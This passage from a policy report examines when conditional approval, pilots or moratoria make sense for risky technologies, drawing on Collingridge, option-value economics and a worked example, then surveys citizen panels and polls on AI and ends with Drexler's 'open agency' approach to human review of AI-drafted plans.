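Even a panel that has thought through its conditions for itself can be wrong to rely on them, because monitoring may find nothing and stopping may come too late. Philosophers and economists had studied such decisions before most of the panels met, and their work helps show when conditional approval is better than unconditional approval, rejection or a moratorium.

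### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early in its life but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

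Collingridge used the car as his example, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Once those effects were obvious, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing those things too.

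Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He assumed that any decision might turn out to be a mistake, and looked for choices that would keep mistakes cheap. He recommended choices that are:

- correctable: people can discover a mistake quickly and put it right at little expense;
- controllable: somebody can change the technology's course in time, and at a low cost;
- flexible: other options stay open;
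- insensitive to error: choosing wrongly costs little more than choosing rightly would have.

People can judge much of this from the technology itself, without predicting its effects. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. When nobody knew what a remedy would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people would lose less by abandoning them.

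Panels that ask for monitoring, retrievability or a trial stage want much the same things that Collingridge recommended. But he mainly advised on which technology to choose, whereas most panels judge only one. A panel judging a nuclear repository can ask for better monitoring but has no way to make the repository small or cheap.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive. He had no good way to work out how much of it is worth paying for, a question economists had already begun to answer.

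### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to logging. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) summarises their argument that, if logging would destroy the forest permanently and nobody yet knows what the forest is worth, it makes sense to pay something to wait for that information.

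An ordinary cost-benefit study would compare logging a forest now with preserving it for ever. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that this leaves out a third choice, which is to keep the forest for now, learn more and then decide. Waiting is worth at least as much as preserving the forest for ever, because the authorities can still choose to preserve it later. It is worth more if they might learn that the forest has little value. Logging now is therefore justified only if it is better than both waiting and permanent preservation. The extra value of being able to decide later is the option value that also came up with nuclear waste.

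Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

According to Fisher, option value arises when the costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. Delay gains nothing if nobody can learn anything by waiting, according to the OECD chapter. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluded that an investor should go ahead only when deferring a project would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the case for caution holds more widely than economists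 had recognised, but it can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

### A worked example

Suppose a new technology has a 0.8 probability of being harmless and a 0.2 probability of being harmful. Full release brings a gain of 100 if it is harmless and a loss of 300 if it is harmful, so full release is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average. Refusal is worth 0, so a panel that could only say yes or no should say yes.

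A free and perfect test would raise the value to 80, because society would still get the gain if the technology was harmless and avoid the loss if it was not. Information can therefore add at most 60, the loss of 300 multiplied by its probability.

Now suppose the panel can ask for a pilot that costs 10 and leads to full release unless it finds harm. If the technology is harmful, the pilot prevents the loss only if three things go well. It must not cause the full harm itself, monitors must detect the harm in time, and stopping must work. Call the chance that the pilot causes the full harm *s*, the chance of timely detection *d* and the chance that stopping works *r*. The chance of preventing the loss is then:

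x = (1 − s) × d × r

The pilot is worth 80 − 10 − 60 × (1 − x), or 10 + 60x. It beats full release only if x is more than 1/6. If x is zero, the pilot is worth 10, which is less than release without monitoring, because society pays for the pilot and suffers the harm anyway.

The panel could also ask for a moratorium, at a loss of 30, during which researchers have a chance *q* of finding the harm without anyone using the technology. If they don't find it, full release follows. The moratorium is worth −10 + 60*q*, so it is better than immediate release if *q* is more than 1/2.

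The table compares the choices when d and q are both 0.9. In the last column, the loss is 3,000 instead of 300, and everything else is the same.

| Choice | Value if the loss is 300 | Value if the loss is 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Full release | 20 | −520 |
| Pilot that cannot cause the full harm (s = 0, r = 1) | 64 | 10 |
| Pilot with an even chance of causing it (s = 0.5, r = 1) | 37 | −260 |
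| Pilot that nobody can stop (r = 0) | 10 | −530 |
| Moratorium | 44 | −10 |

With the smaller loss, the safe pilot is the best choice unless s is more than about 0.37, when the moratorium becomes better. With the larger loss, the pilot is better than refusal only if x is more than about 0.88. Since d is 0.9, even a 2% chance that the pilot causes the full harm makes refusal slightly better. When the possible loss is very large, conditional approval can be nearly as bad as release, even though it may look like a moderate position between release and refusal.

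The example assumes that the pilot and the moratorium never give false alarms. If a harmless technology failed the pilot one time in ten, the pilot's value would fall by 8. The example also counts harm stopped in time as zero, and its costs of 10 and 30 include any benefits lost through delay. It assumes that nobody can correct a full release later, which makes the pilot look better than it would if regulators could recall the product. Because the example uses averages, it leaves out any special dislike of large losses. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them.

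### What the panels' conditions change

Many conditions that panels ask for would change one of the three chances. Containment makes it less likely that a trial causes the full harm, which is why the bacteria used in Cambridge were weakened. Monitoring, baselines and labels improve detection. Retrievability, money set aside for removal and an authority with the power to act make stopping more likely to work.

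Because x is the three chances multiplied together, it cannot be higher than the smallest of them. Suppose the pilot is safe and monitors have a 90% chance of detecting harm, but the authorities have only a 10% chance of stopping the technology. Then x is 0.09. Perfect monitoring would raise it only to 0.10, while a 50% chance of stopping would raise it to 0.45. A panel that has already asked for monitoring may gain more by specifying who must act on the results than by asking for more monitoring, especially since regulators have left some drugs on the market after failed trials.

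A pilot's chance of detecting harm depends on the kind of harm. Detecting rare harms requires large numbers of people. A trial with 1,000 patients has only about a 10% chance of including a case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Slow harms may appear only after the trial has ended. Harms that depend on total use are the hardest to detect on a small scale. If CFCs had first been tried in a single city, even excellent monitoring would have found no harm, because the amount released would have been too small to damage the ozone layer noticeably.

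In another form of Collingridge's dilemma, a technology's harms become easier to detect as it spreads, but the technology becomes harder to stop. Suppose monitors have a 10% chance of detecting a harm in a village trial, 50% in a regional trial and 90% in a national one, while the chance that stopping works falls from 100% to 60% and then to 10%. Leaving aside any harm from the trials themselves, x is 0.10 for the village, 0.30 for the region and 0.09 for the country. With the other figures unchanged, only the regional trial would be better than immediate release. A panel that asks for a small trial may therefore also need to ask for a larger one, before the technology becomes too widespread to stop.

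*Social Control of Technological Risks* looks at how people have coped with the dilemma in practice. Risks from scientific research have been easier to manage than many others. Risks with a newly discovered cause and risks from technologies with broad, poorly defined capabilities have been among the harder ones. This suggests that conditions work best in settings like the Cambridge laboratories, where people know where the experiments are and can stop them.

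Conditions about fairness do not fit into this calculation. The embryo jury wanted people with edited genomes to have equal access to insurance, a condition that would be just as reasonable even if scientists could predict the effects of editing perfectly.

### When nobody knows the odds

The example gives the harm a probability and a size, so it describes risk. When outcomes cannot be foreseen, nobody has those numbers, and a panel that made them up would only make its decision look more precise than it is.

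Croy objects that Collingridge's advice to prefer correctable options itself requires some foresight. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because people lacked the foresight and the instruments. Without some estimate of costs, a developer can't decide how much to spend on flexibility. The mistakes might also prove trivial, and then the money spent correcting them would be wasted. Croy thinks people who were completely ignorant of the outcomes would have no reason to prefer the correctable option and might as well choose at random.

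People still need fewer numbers than the example suggests to choose between a pilot and immediate release. The gain of 100 doesn't affect the choice, since both options would bring it if the technology was harmless. The pilot is better if x times the expected loss is more than the pilot's cost, which in the example means 60x must be more than 10. A panel can ask whether this seems plausible across a range of guesses, and sometimes it won't. If the chance of losing 300 were only 1%, the expected loss would be 3, so no pilot costing 10 could be worth it.

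Collingridge was right that people can estimate some of the other inputs from the technology itself, even if they don't know what the harm will be. An engineer can test whether a machine can remove a waste package without knowing why anyone might want to remove it. A biologist can say whether a modified organism is likely to reproduce in the wild, which affects whether anyone could stop its spread.

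Nobody can calculate d, the chance of noticing a harm that nobody has imagined, so any figure for it would be a guess. A panel can still recognise some situations in which the chance is close to zero, such as when nobody has recorded a baseline or a trial will end before slow effects could appear.

Choosing between a pilot and refusal requires more information, because the answer now depends on the gain and can change with the size of the worst loss. It nearly changed when the loss rose from 300 to 3,000. If people disagree about whether a disaster is possible at all, the calculation can't settle the matter, but it does show them that they disagree about the size of the loss. More monitoring may do little to change that disagreement.

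Croy's own solution starts from the fact that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but after decades of experience with ordinary cars, people could predict its effects much better than they could have predicted the car's in 1908. When people know very little, he recommends developing several alternatives and ensuring that some are correctable. This rule is more modest than Collingridge's and allows a less flexible approach when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. A panel can follow the rule only if someone gives it more than one alternative to consider.

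### Delay has victims too

Supporters of caution often appeal to the precautionary principle, but its versions differ greatly. The Rio Declaration, signed at a 1992 United Nations conference, states that when serious or irreversible damage is possible, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature goes further, stating that activities should not proceed unless people fully understand their possible harms.

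Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects to the stronger kind of precautionary principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Releasing a technology and withholding it both create risks, so a rule against creating risks would forbid both. People seem able to follow such a rule only because they overlook some of the dangers, partly because of loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than missing an equal gain. They may worry about what a new crop could do to them and forget about those who go without it.

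Golden Rice is probably the best-known example. Scientists added genes to the rice so that its grains would contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because approval of the rice was delayed. They used Arrow and Fisher's approach but also counted benefits that children could never recover, since a child who goes blind while the authorities wait for more evidence has suffered an irreversible harm too.

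The estimate assumes that the rice could have been in use for most of that decade and that regulation and opposition caused the delay. This is doubtful, because in 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was breeding Golden Rice for Asian farmers, reported that its leading version yielded less than local varieties in field trials. At least part of the delay therefore came from unfinished breeding. Wesseler and Zilberman acknowledge in a later article, *Golden Rice*, that their work drew some criticism on social media, but they still put the cost of delay at billions of dollars. Even if the true number of years of life lost were a tenth of their estimate, it would be about 140,000.

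The same approach can also favour waiting. The OECD chapter cites earlier work in which Wesseler suggested that postponing GM crops in Europe had some value. Waiting did much more harm in India, where some children had too little vitamin A, than in Europe, where shoppers had plenty of other food. A moratorium that seems sensible to a panel in a rich country may be a poor model for a country where people urgently need the product.

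In the worked example, the loss from the moratorium should include the harm to people who suffer because of the delay. If researchers have a 90% chance of finding the technology's harm, the moratorium is better than immediate release as long as the loss from it is less than 54. If the loss is greater, the panel should release the technology at once and accept the risk. The objection therefore applies more to moratoria and prior conditions than to continuing conditions, which let people use a technology while monitoring goes on. It also applies to refusal, although the people who would have benefited are easy to forget because nobody ever identifies them.

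A demand for certainty is much harder to defend, because no study can provide it. In April 2024 a Philippine appeals court revoked the permits to grow Golden Rice and a GM aubergine commercially. Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* reports that the court cited the lack of "full scientific certainty" about their effects. But according to Galvez (2024), in *CA halts planting of Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*, the halt would last until the authorities had strengthened their risk assessment and monitoring, which is a more practical condition because a government can meet it. The national rice institute, PhilRice, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, arguing that the rice could help poor communities.

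Sunstein still accepts that it can be worth paying extra to keep options open, provided that people also count the irreversible losses that caution can cause. Few panels have asked for proof of complete safety, and even the Australian panel that called for a halt in 1999 did not.

### Can small steps lock a technology in?

Each stage of a staged introduction can make stopping less attractive, even though the stages are meant to give people chances to stop. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build, in five stages of 20 each, and will produce benefits worth only 50. Nobody who knew this would start. But if the authority learns it only after the fourth stage, it has already spent 80, and finishing the plant costs another 20 and brings in 50. Even an authority that reasons perfectly and feels no political pressure should then finish it. The country ends up with a plant it would have refused at the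 beginning, although every decision was reasonable when it was made.

Political pressure adds to the problem, because a pilot creates jobs and customers, and officials stake their reputations on its success. Genus and Stirling also describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners who fear shortages forecast high demand and build plenty of power stations. Consumers then get used to the extra supply and use more energy, which makes the forecast look right. A pilot could mislead people in a similar way if its organisers took the demand it created as proof that people had always needed the technology.

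Lock-in can make the pilot in the worked example worse than a moratorium. If the authorities stop a harmful technology only half the time, the safe pilot is worth 37 instead of 64, while the moratorium is worth 44. The pilot would still be better than immediate release as long as stopping worked at least about one time in five. If the loss were 3,000, stopping would have to work more than 98% of the time for the pilot to be better than refusal.

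A panel can reduce the danger by asking for the most informative tests before the largest spending, as the French waste panel seems to have wanted. It can also ask the authorities to decide in advance which results would end the project, and to give that decision to people who do not depend on the project. Permission that expires after each stage puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but an expiry date is of little use if the permission stays valid while governments argue, as happened with GM maize in the EU.

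Conditions on approval don't help if people stop developing the alternatives. Genus and Stirling criticise attempts to govern innovation that focus on how to follow an existing path and neglect the choice between paths. A country that spends 20 years and all its research money on trials of one technology may end up with nothing else to switch to. Paying for research on other options during the trials would give it more flexibility, even though some of that money would be wasted.

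Collingridge wanted different groups to share power over each step, "each having a veto". This would make stopping easier, but it would also let one group block a useful technology, and the people who needed it would suffer from the delay. Genus and Stirling point out that he did not explain how to decide in advance who counts as affected, or how weaker groups could influence decisions.

Delay can create lock-in too. During Switzerland's long moratorium, companies had little reason to develop GM crops for Swiss farmers, and without such crops few farmers had a reason to ask for the ban to end.

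## What have citizen panels decided about AI?

Most people had started using AI before anyone asked a citizen panel whether they should. When organisers surveyed French-speaking Switzerland ahead of an assembly in November 2025, 87% of respondents had already tried an AI tool. Panels have therefore mostly discussed how people should use AI rather than whether to introduce it. None of the main panels rejected AI as a whole. One jury wanted to keep a halt on new data centres, another rejected chatbots in youth mental health care, and most of the others accepted AI on conditions.

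### Ireland's youth juries, 2026

*Irish Young People Decode AI* (Murray, 2026) reports the verdicts of 48 people aged 12 to 22, whom the National Youth Council of Ireland divided into six juries of eight. A computer program picked them at random from volunteers, within quotas that it could not always meet. Half were aged 15 to 17, twice the target, and none were Travellers or Roma. Each jury met once online and then for one day in Dublin, with about half an hour for an expert witness. A typical citizens' jury lasts four days, so these verdicts rest on much less evidence than most.

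The jury on the environment accepted data centres as important to the Irish economy, but recommended keeping the country's moratorium on new ones until systems were in place to ensure that they fitted Ireland's emission targets. The jurors took the idea from Singapore, which halted new data centres from 2019 to 2022 while it worked out environmental safeguards. The only briefing Murray mentions for this jury was a paper by an employee of Microsoft, which runs data centres in Ireland, so the briefing was probably not the source of the jury's recommendation.

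The jury's condition for lifting a halt is easier to check than "enough knowledge", but people can still argue about whether the systems are good enough. Ireland's grid operator had informally halted most new data centre connections around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced that halt with conditions: new centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand, and must get most of their electricity from new renewable projects. A company could say that this meets the jury's condition, and an environmental group could reply that many centres will generate their own power from gas, whose emissions count towards the emission targets.

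The jury on chatbots opposed a ban on AI for young people, but it said that chatbots should have no place in Ireland's youth mental health system and should never replace therapists. This is a refusal, because the jurors named nothing that would change their minds, such as a trial showing that a chatbot helped. They knew people their own age who had turned to chatbots because they could not find help nearby. If the health service follows the jury's advice without hiring more therapists, some of those people will get no official help.

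The jury on jobs asked employers to try out any AI tool that might lead to redundancies, evaluate it and compare it with human work before cutting jobs. The trial would come before the step that is hardest to undo, since a company can cancel a software licence much more easily than it can rehire a team. But the jury did not say what result should stop the employer from cutting jobs. A company could find that the tool performed slightly worse than its staff at a tenth of the cost, and still dismiss them.

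### French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025

The Swiss assembly had more time and more freedom to choose its topics. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the centre, part of the federal technology institute in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents. Of these, 734 answered a survey, 177 were willing to take part, and 40 met for four days over two weekends. With no set question, the members listed their own concerns, voted on them, narrowed them to five issues and wrote 20 proposals.

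Among other things, they wanted:

- a federal office for AI;
- an independent body to audit whether AI tools meet ethical standards;
- a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses;
- a label for work made by humans;
- a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work.

The members welcomed AI's potential, so their verdict is closest to conditional approval. But the proposals are requests rather than conditions, because the assembly did not say that AI should wait for any of them or stop if the government ignored them. AI companies have little reason to support the proposals, since they would lose nothing if the proposals failed.

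Survey respondents were very or extremely concerned about hacking (81%), fake content (77%), privacy (65%), AI systems becoming too powerful or uncontrollable (63%) and job losses (59%). The assembly made proposals about four of these, but none specifically about uncontrollable AI. Yet EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that preventing uncontrolled AI ranked third among the survey's political priorities, with 40% of respondents choosing it as one of their top two. In the preamble, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", members did call for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves.

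The choice of speakers may explain the gap. The opening talks covered how AI works, its data and energy needs, Swiss projects, digital sovereignty and data security. The centre does not list loss of control among the topics in its account of these talks. Members may also have felt able to write a sensible proposal about retraining but not about controlling a machine smarter than themselves.

One proposal asks for lasting public money for AI research and names the institute that organised the assembly as a possible recipient. Members rated the organisers as highly neutral, and Swiss citizens could easily have thought of the institute on their own, but an outside organiser would have avoided doubts about its influence on the proposal. On average, members also reported a more favourable view of AI by the end. There was no comparison group for the 39 who answered the final questionnaire, so news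 about AI during those two weeks could have contributed to the change.

### Stanford's deliberative polls, autumn 2025

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a deliberative poll about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, for instance by booking a flight or paying a bill. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were open to these riskier uses with safeguards for privacy and user control, such as requiring the user to approve an action before it became final.

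That is conditional approval, but its limits depended heavily on the questionnaire. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users saw the most value in them. Neither question was about whether companies should build agents at all. A deliberative poll should also show how much opinions changed, but neither summary gives before-and-after figures. It is therefore unclear whether participants became more open to risky uses during the discussions or already were.

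A month earlier, Stanford ran a poll about a Colorado law on computer systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 people who answered the surveys but did not join the discussions.

The Colorado groups, with 52 participants and 67 controls, are too small to show much. If Stanford compared final answers to a yes-or-no question that split opinion roughly evenly, the two groups would have to differ by about 18 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. For the national groups, about 9 points would be enough. Researchers can detect smaller effects by tracking how each person's answer changed.

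The poll measured support for separate proposals, so it doesn't fit any of the four kinds of verdict. Its subject is still relevant because the law contained a right of appeal. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American research group, explains that the original law gave people who received an unfavourable decision the right to hear the reasons, correct their data and, if feasible, appeal to a human. Colorado's politicians have since weakened it. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that people will keep the right to human review only in some cases and that many industries are exempt. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

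Technology companies had commissioned deliberation on AI before. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on an earlier forum for Meta about chatbots, and a 2025 report with the same title, by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, covers a follow-up with nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. By contrast, parliaments, ministries and charities convened most of the panels on GM food and nuclear waste. A company can act on a result without waiting for a law, but it also has a say in which questions people answer.

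### Earlier panels

IPPOSI, an Irish patients' organisation, convened a jury of 24 people on AI in healthcare. They made 25 recommendations about how to use it, which amounts to conditional approval.

In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, 60 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how the EU should use and govern AI. They too accepted AI under rules and human control. The timing made it hard for them to influence much, because EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act, the main European law on AI, in December 2023. The European Parliament voted for it in March 2024, while the panel was still meeting.

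Two British juries in 2019 dealt most directly with AI systems that nobody understands. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues asked 36 people in Coventry and Manchester to choose between computer systems that explained their decisions and one that was more accurate than human experts but gave no explanation. Most jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but they gave more weight to explanations for selecting job applicants and deciding which offenders should go on a rehabilitation programme.

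The jurors had a sensible reason for treating the cases differently. Doctors eventually find out whether a patient had a stroke, so they can check a system's record without knowing how it works, whereas an employer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. But the organisers had told the jurors how accurate each system was. Somebody has to establish a new system's accuracy first, which may be difficult if its answers are too complicated for people to check.

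| Panel | Members | Subject | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish youth jury, 2026 | 8 | Data centres and the environment | Moratorium with a release condition |
| Irish youth jury, 2026 | 8 | Chatbots and companions | Conditional approval; refusal for youth mental health care |
| Four other Irish youth juries, 2026 | 32 | Misinformation, education, jobs, law | Conditional approval |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 | Members chose the issues | Conditional approval, mostly as requests |
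| US and Indian poll, 2025 | 503 | AI agents | Conditional approval for riskier uses |
| US poll, 2025 | 254 | Colorado's AI law | No overall verdict |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 | AI in the EU | Conditional approval |
| Irish health jury | 24 | AI in healthcare | Conditional approval |
| British juries, 2019 | 36 | Accuracy or explanation | Approval without explanations in medicine; more demand for them elsewhere |

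### Familiar conditions

Many of the conditions are versions of what earlier panels wanted for GM food. The most common demand is for disclosure, the equivalent of labelling. The Irish chatbot jury wanted a continuous warning that "This is not a real person". Participants in the poll on agents wanted to know when they were dealing with one, and 90% of the Swiss survey's respondents thought AI systems should always identify themselves as AI.

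These labels are harder to check than those on most GM food. A laboratory can detect the altered DNA in a GM bean, but the Irish jurors noticed that people can crop out an AI watermark and that home-made models may not add one. They still called for better watermarks. The Swiss assembly proposed labelling human work instead, much as farmers label food "GM-free". The people who benefit from the label would then have to prove that they deserve it. But the label would not warn anyone about a fake video, because most genuine videos would also lack it.

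The Irish jury on laws wanted impartial bodies to carry out risk assessments that companies now do themselves. The Swiss audit body would serve a similar purpose. The case of GM maize in Spain shows why impartiality matters, since the company that sold the seed also monitored it and was slow to make improvements.

The same Irish jury wanted companies to be liable for their systems' output. It cited Tara, a government chatbot for citizenship applicants, whose disclaimer said the department accepted no responsibility for errors. The jurors asked the EU to adopt its proposed AI liability directive, but the EU had withdrawn it in October 2025. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone whose application failed because of a wrong answer from Tara would probably get nothing.

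### New conditions and missing ones

Human oversight is the main new condition. An AI agent can spend someone's money, so participants in the poll on agents wanted to make the final decision. Nobody asked for this with GM plants, because plants do not make decisions about people. The condition for agents applies to every action, whereas a GM crop needed permission only once every ten years. People therefore have far more chances to stop a mistake, as long as they read what they are approving.

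The right to an explanation is also new. The Irish jury on jobs wanted rejected applicants to be able to ask how and why an AI system had made the decision. This is weaker than a right of appeal, because the employer could explain the decision without changing it. Several panels also wanted people to be able to avoid AI. Shoppers could avoid GM food by buying something else, but someone whose search engine or messaging app adds AI may have no setting to turn it off. One Irish jury wanted a right to opt out. Another wanted such features to stay off until the user turned them on, which protects people who never look at the settings.

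Reversibility has almost disappeared from panels' recommendations on AI. None of the 20 Swiss proposals or the Irish recommendations addresses who could withdraw an AI system that turned out to be harmful, or how. A company can within minutes switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, while removing buried waste takes years, so the jurors may have thought the answer was obvious. However, the Irish education jury suggested building a public chatbot for students on Llama, a model that anyone can download. That would protect schools if a company closed its service, but nobody could recall the downloaded copies.

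In a survey described in Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, people wanted AI agents that ask before acting and make errors easy to undo. Among those who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake. These findings are about mistakes in people's own affairs, such as a wrong payment, which are much simpler to undo than a whole industry's dependence on AI.

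Panels also rarely asked for trials. All except the Irish jury on jobs accepted AI products that companies had released to everyone at once. No panel asked for long-running public measurements like those that revealed the ozone hole. The Irish chatbot jury came closest when it asked the government to fund research on how AI affects young people's social development. Researchers will have difficulty establishing a baseline because most teenagers already use AI.

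### Polls on pausing AI

Polls give a different impression, partly because pollsters have asked about a halt directly. In March 2023 thousands of researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The following month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed Americans after showing them arguments from both sides, and estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed one. YouGov polls that month put support at around 60% or more.

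In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a poll of 2,000 American adults about AI that surpasses humans. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop such AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted fast development with little regulation. The 64% combines supporters of a moratorium with supporters of a permanent ban, and a respondent who wanted only ordinary safety testing might well have chosen the answer about proving safety first.

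The institute released the poll alongside the Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 100,000 people have signed. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". This prohibition is in effect a moratorium with two release conditions. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, by contrast, simply calls for a ban on developing superintelligence because it could cause human extinction.

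The first release condition requires a scientific consensus, and people who disagree about AI will probably disagree about whether scientists have reached one. It is also hard to see how scientists could agree that a system was controllable before anyone had built something similar. The second condition, strong public support, might be easier to test. A large deliberative poll could measure whether informed people supported going ahead, though somebody would have to decide in advance how much support counts as strong. Switzerland's GM moratorium suggests that public opposition can outlast reassuring research by many years, so the first condition could be met long before the second.

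Other surveys show that people support conditions even before they deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 Californian adults and found that majorities put safety ahead of innovation. Majorities also thought the government should make AI companies test their most advanced systems and present a detailed plan for preventing harm. This is a more demanding prior condition than most panels have set, although people can easily agree to a proposal that a pollster reads to them.

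California's consultation falls between a poll and a panel. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (California Governor's Office, 2026) announced an open questionnaire on AI and work, followed by live discussions among a smaller group chosen to reflect the workforce. In October 2026 the state published the themes with the strongest support. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), people wanted accountability from AI companies for harm, protection from AI's demand for resources, and rules about where and how AI can be used safely. Anyone could answer the questionnaire, so people with strong views were probably overrepresented.

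The polls asked whether to stop developing powerful AI, while the panels mostly discussed chatbots, recruitment software and data centres, so the difference in their answers doesn't show that deliberation makes people less cautious. A person could consistently want a worldwide halt to the development of powerful AI and only strict labels for chatbots. Separating the effect of deliberation from the effect of the question would require an experiment that put the same question to a panel and to a random sample. Frazier (2026) argues in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how the public would judge particular proposals.

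### Panels on more powerful systems

Most panels on AI have considered systems that people already use, not systems beyond human understanding. This was only partly the organisers' choice. Applicants to the Irish youth juries could vote on the topics, and "Experimental AIs & Testing" got 25 votes, while the future of jobs got 107. Most of these young people apparently preferred subjects that already affected them.

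Project Save the World, a network that campaigns on global dangers, did consider a pause. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes five weekly discussions that the network held with its members from late October 2025. They agreed that developers should build AI to choose actions that a fully informed human would accept. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) says that the group would ideally pause AI development until developers could do this, but called a pause "unrealistic" because important projects already depended on AI. It recommended international regulation instead. The participants were volunteers from the network, so this was not a lay panel.

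That judgement might be different now. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that AI development needed to slow down, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to support an international slowdown. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that companies and governments would prefer a shared slowdown to a race, but each fears that the others will carry on. Landemore and Tang say that trust requires a way to check who is keeping to an agreement and a witness whom all sides believe. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents the world's population and is independent of companies and governments.

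An assembly could judge how much danger is acceptable and in return for what, but it would still depend on technical inspectors to check what happens inside a data centre. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging acceptable danger, because the task concerns values and leaves time for reflection. However, the danger from a superintelligent system is disputed, so members could agree that a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe was too high and still not know whether the real chance was higher or lower.

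The wording of the charge would matter as much as it did for the embryo jury. An assembly asked how fast AI should advance has no obvious way to say that it should stop, and one asked whether to prohibit superintelligence may not discuss the conditions for allowing it. The members would need a question that allowed both answers, and witnesses who disagreed about whether anyone could control such a system. Interest in holding more assemblies is growing. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes an event whose 99 participants included people with a professional interest in AI. The resulting report called for a citizens' assembly. In September 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation in international AI governance, was still designing its community assemblies.

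## Would lay reviewers' conditions work on a plan made by an AI that outthinks them?

The panels on AI mostly discussed products that a citizen can understand in a weekend, such as chatbots. They would have a harder job if a government asked them whether to carry out a plan drafted by an AI system more capable than any person, such as a plan to end a crop disease. Their expert witnesses might not fully understand the plan either. No lay panel appears to have reviewed such a plan, but some researchers have designed AI systems around the step where people decide whether to carry out a plan.

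### Open agencies

Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues for dividing work among AI systems with different jobs, which he calls an "open agency", rather than relying on a single AI that has its own goals, plans in private and then acts. People supply a goal, and several AI systems draft plans for reaching it. Other systems compare and criticise the drafts to help people choose one. Further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors check the results so that people can revise the plan.

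Drexler thinks this separation would make mistakes less dangerous, because the plan has to be written down where people and other systems can examine it and reject it if it is poorly explained. But very capable models could fill any of the roles, so the plans could still be beyond human understanding. Sceptics add that planning takes more intelligence than the other roles, so a planner good enough to be useful would be as hard to trust as a single powerful AI. Drexler gives the public no particular role, so a company's managers, a government or a citizens' panel could set the goals.

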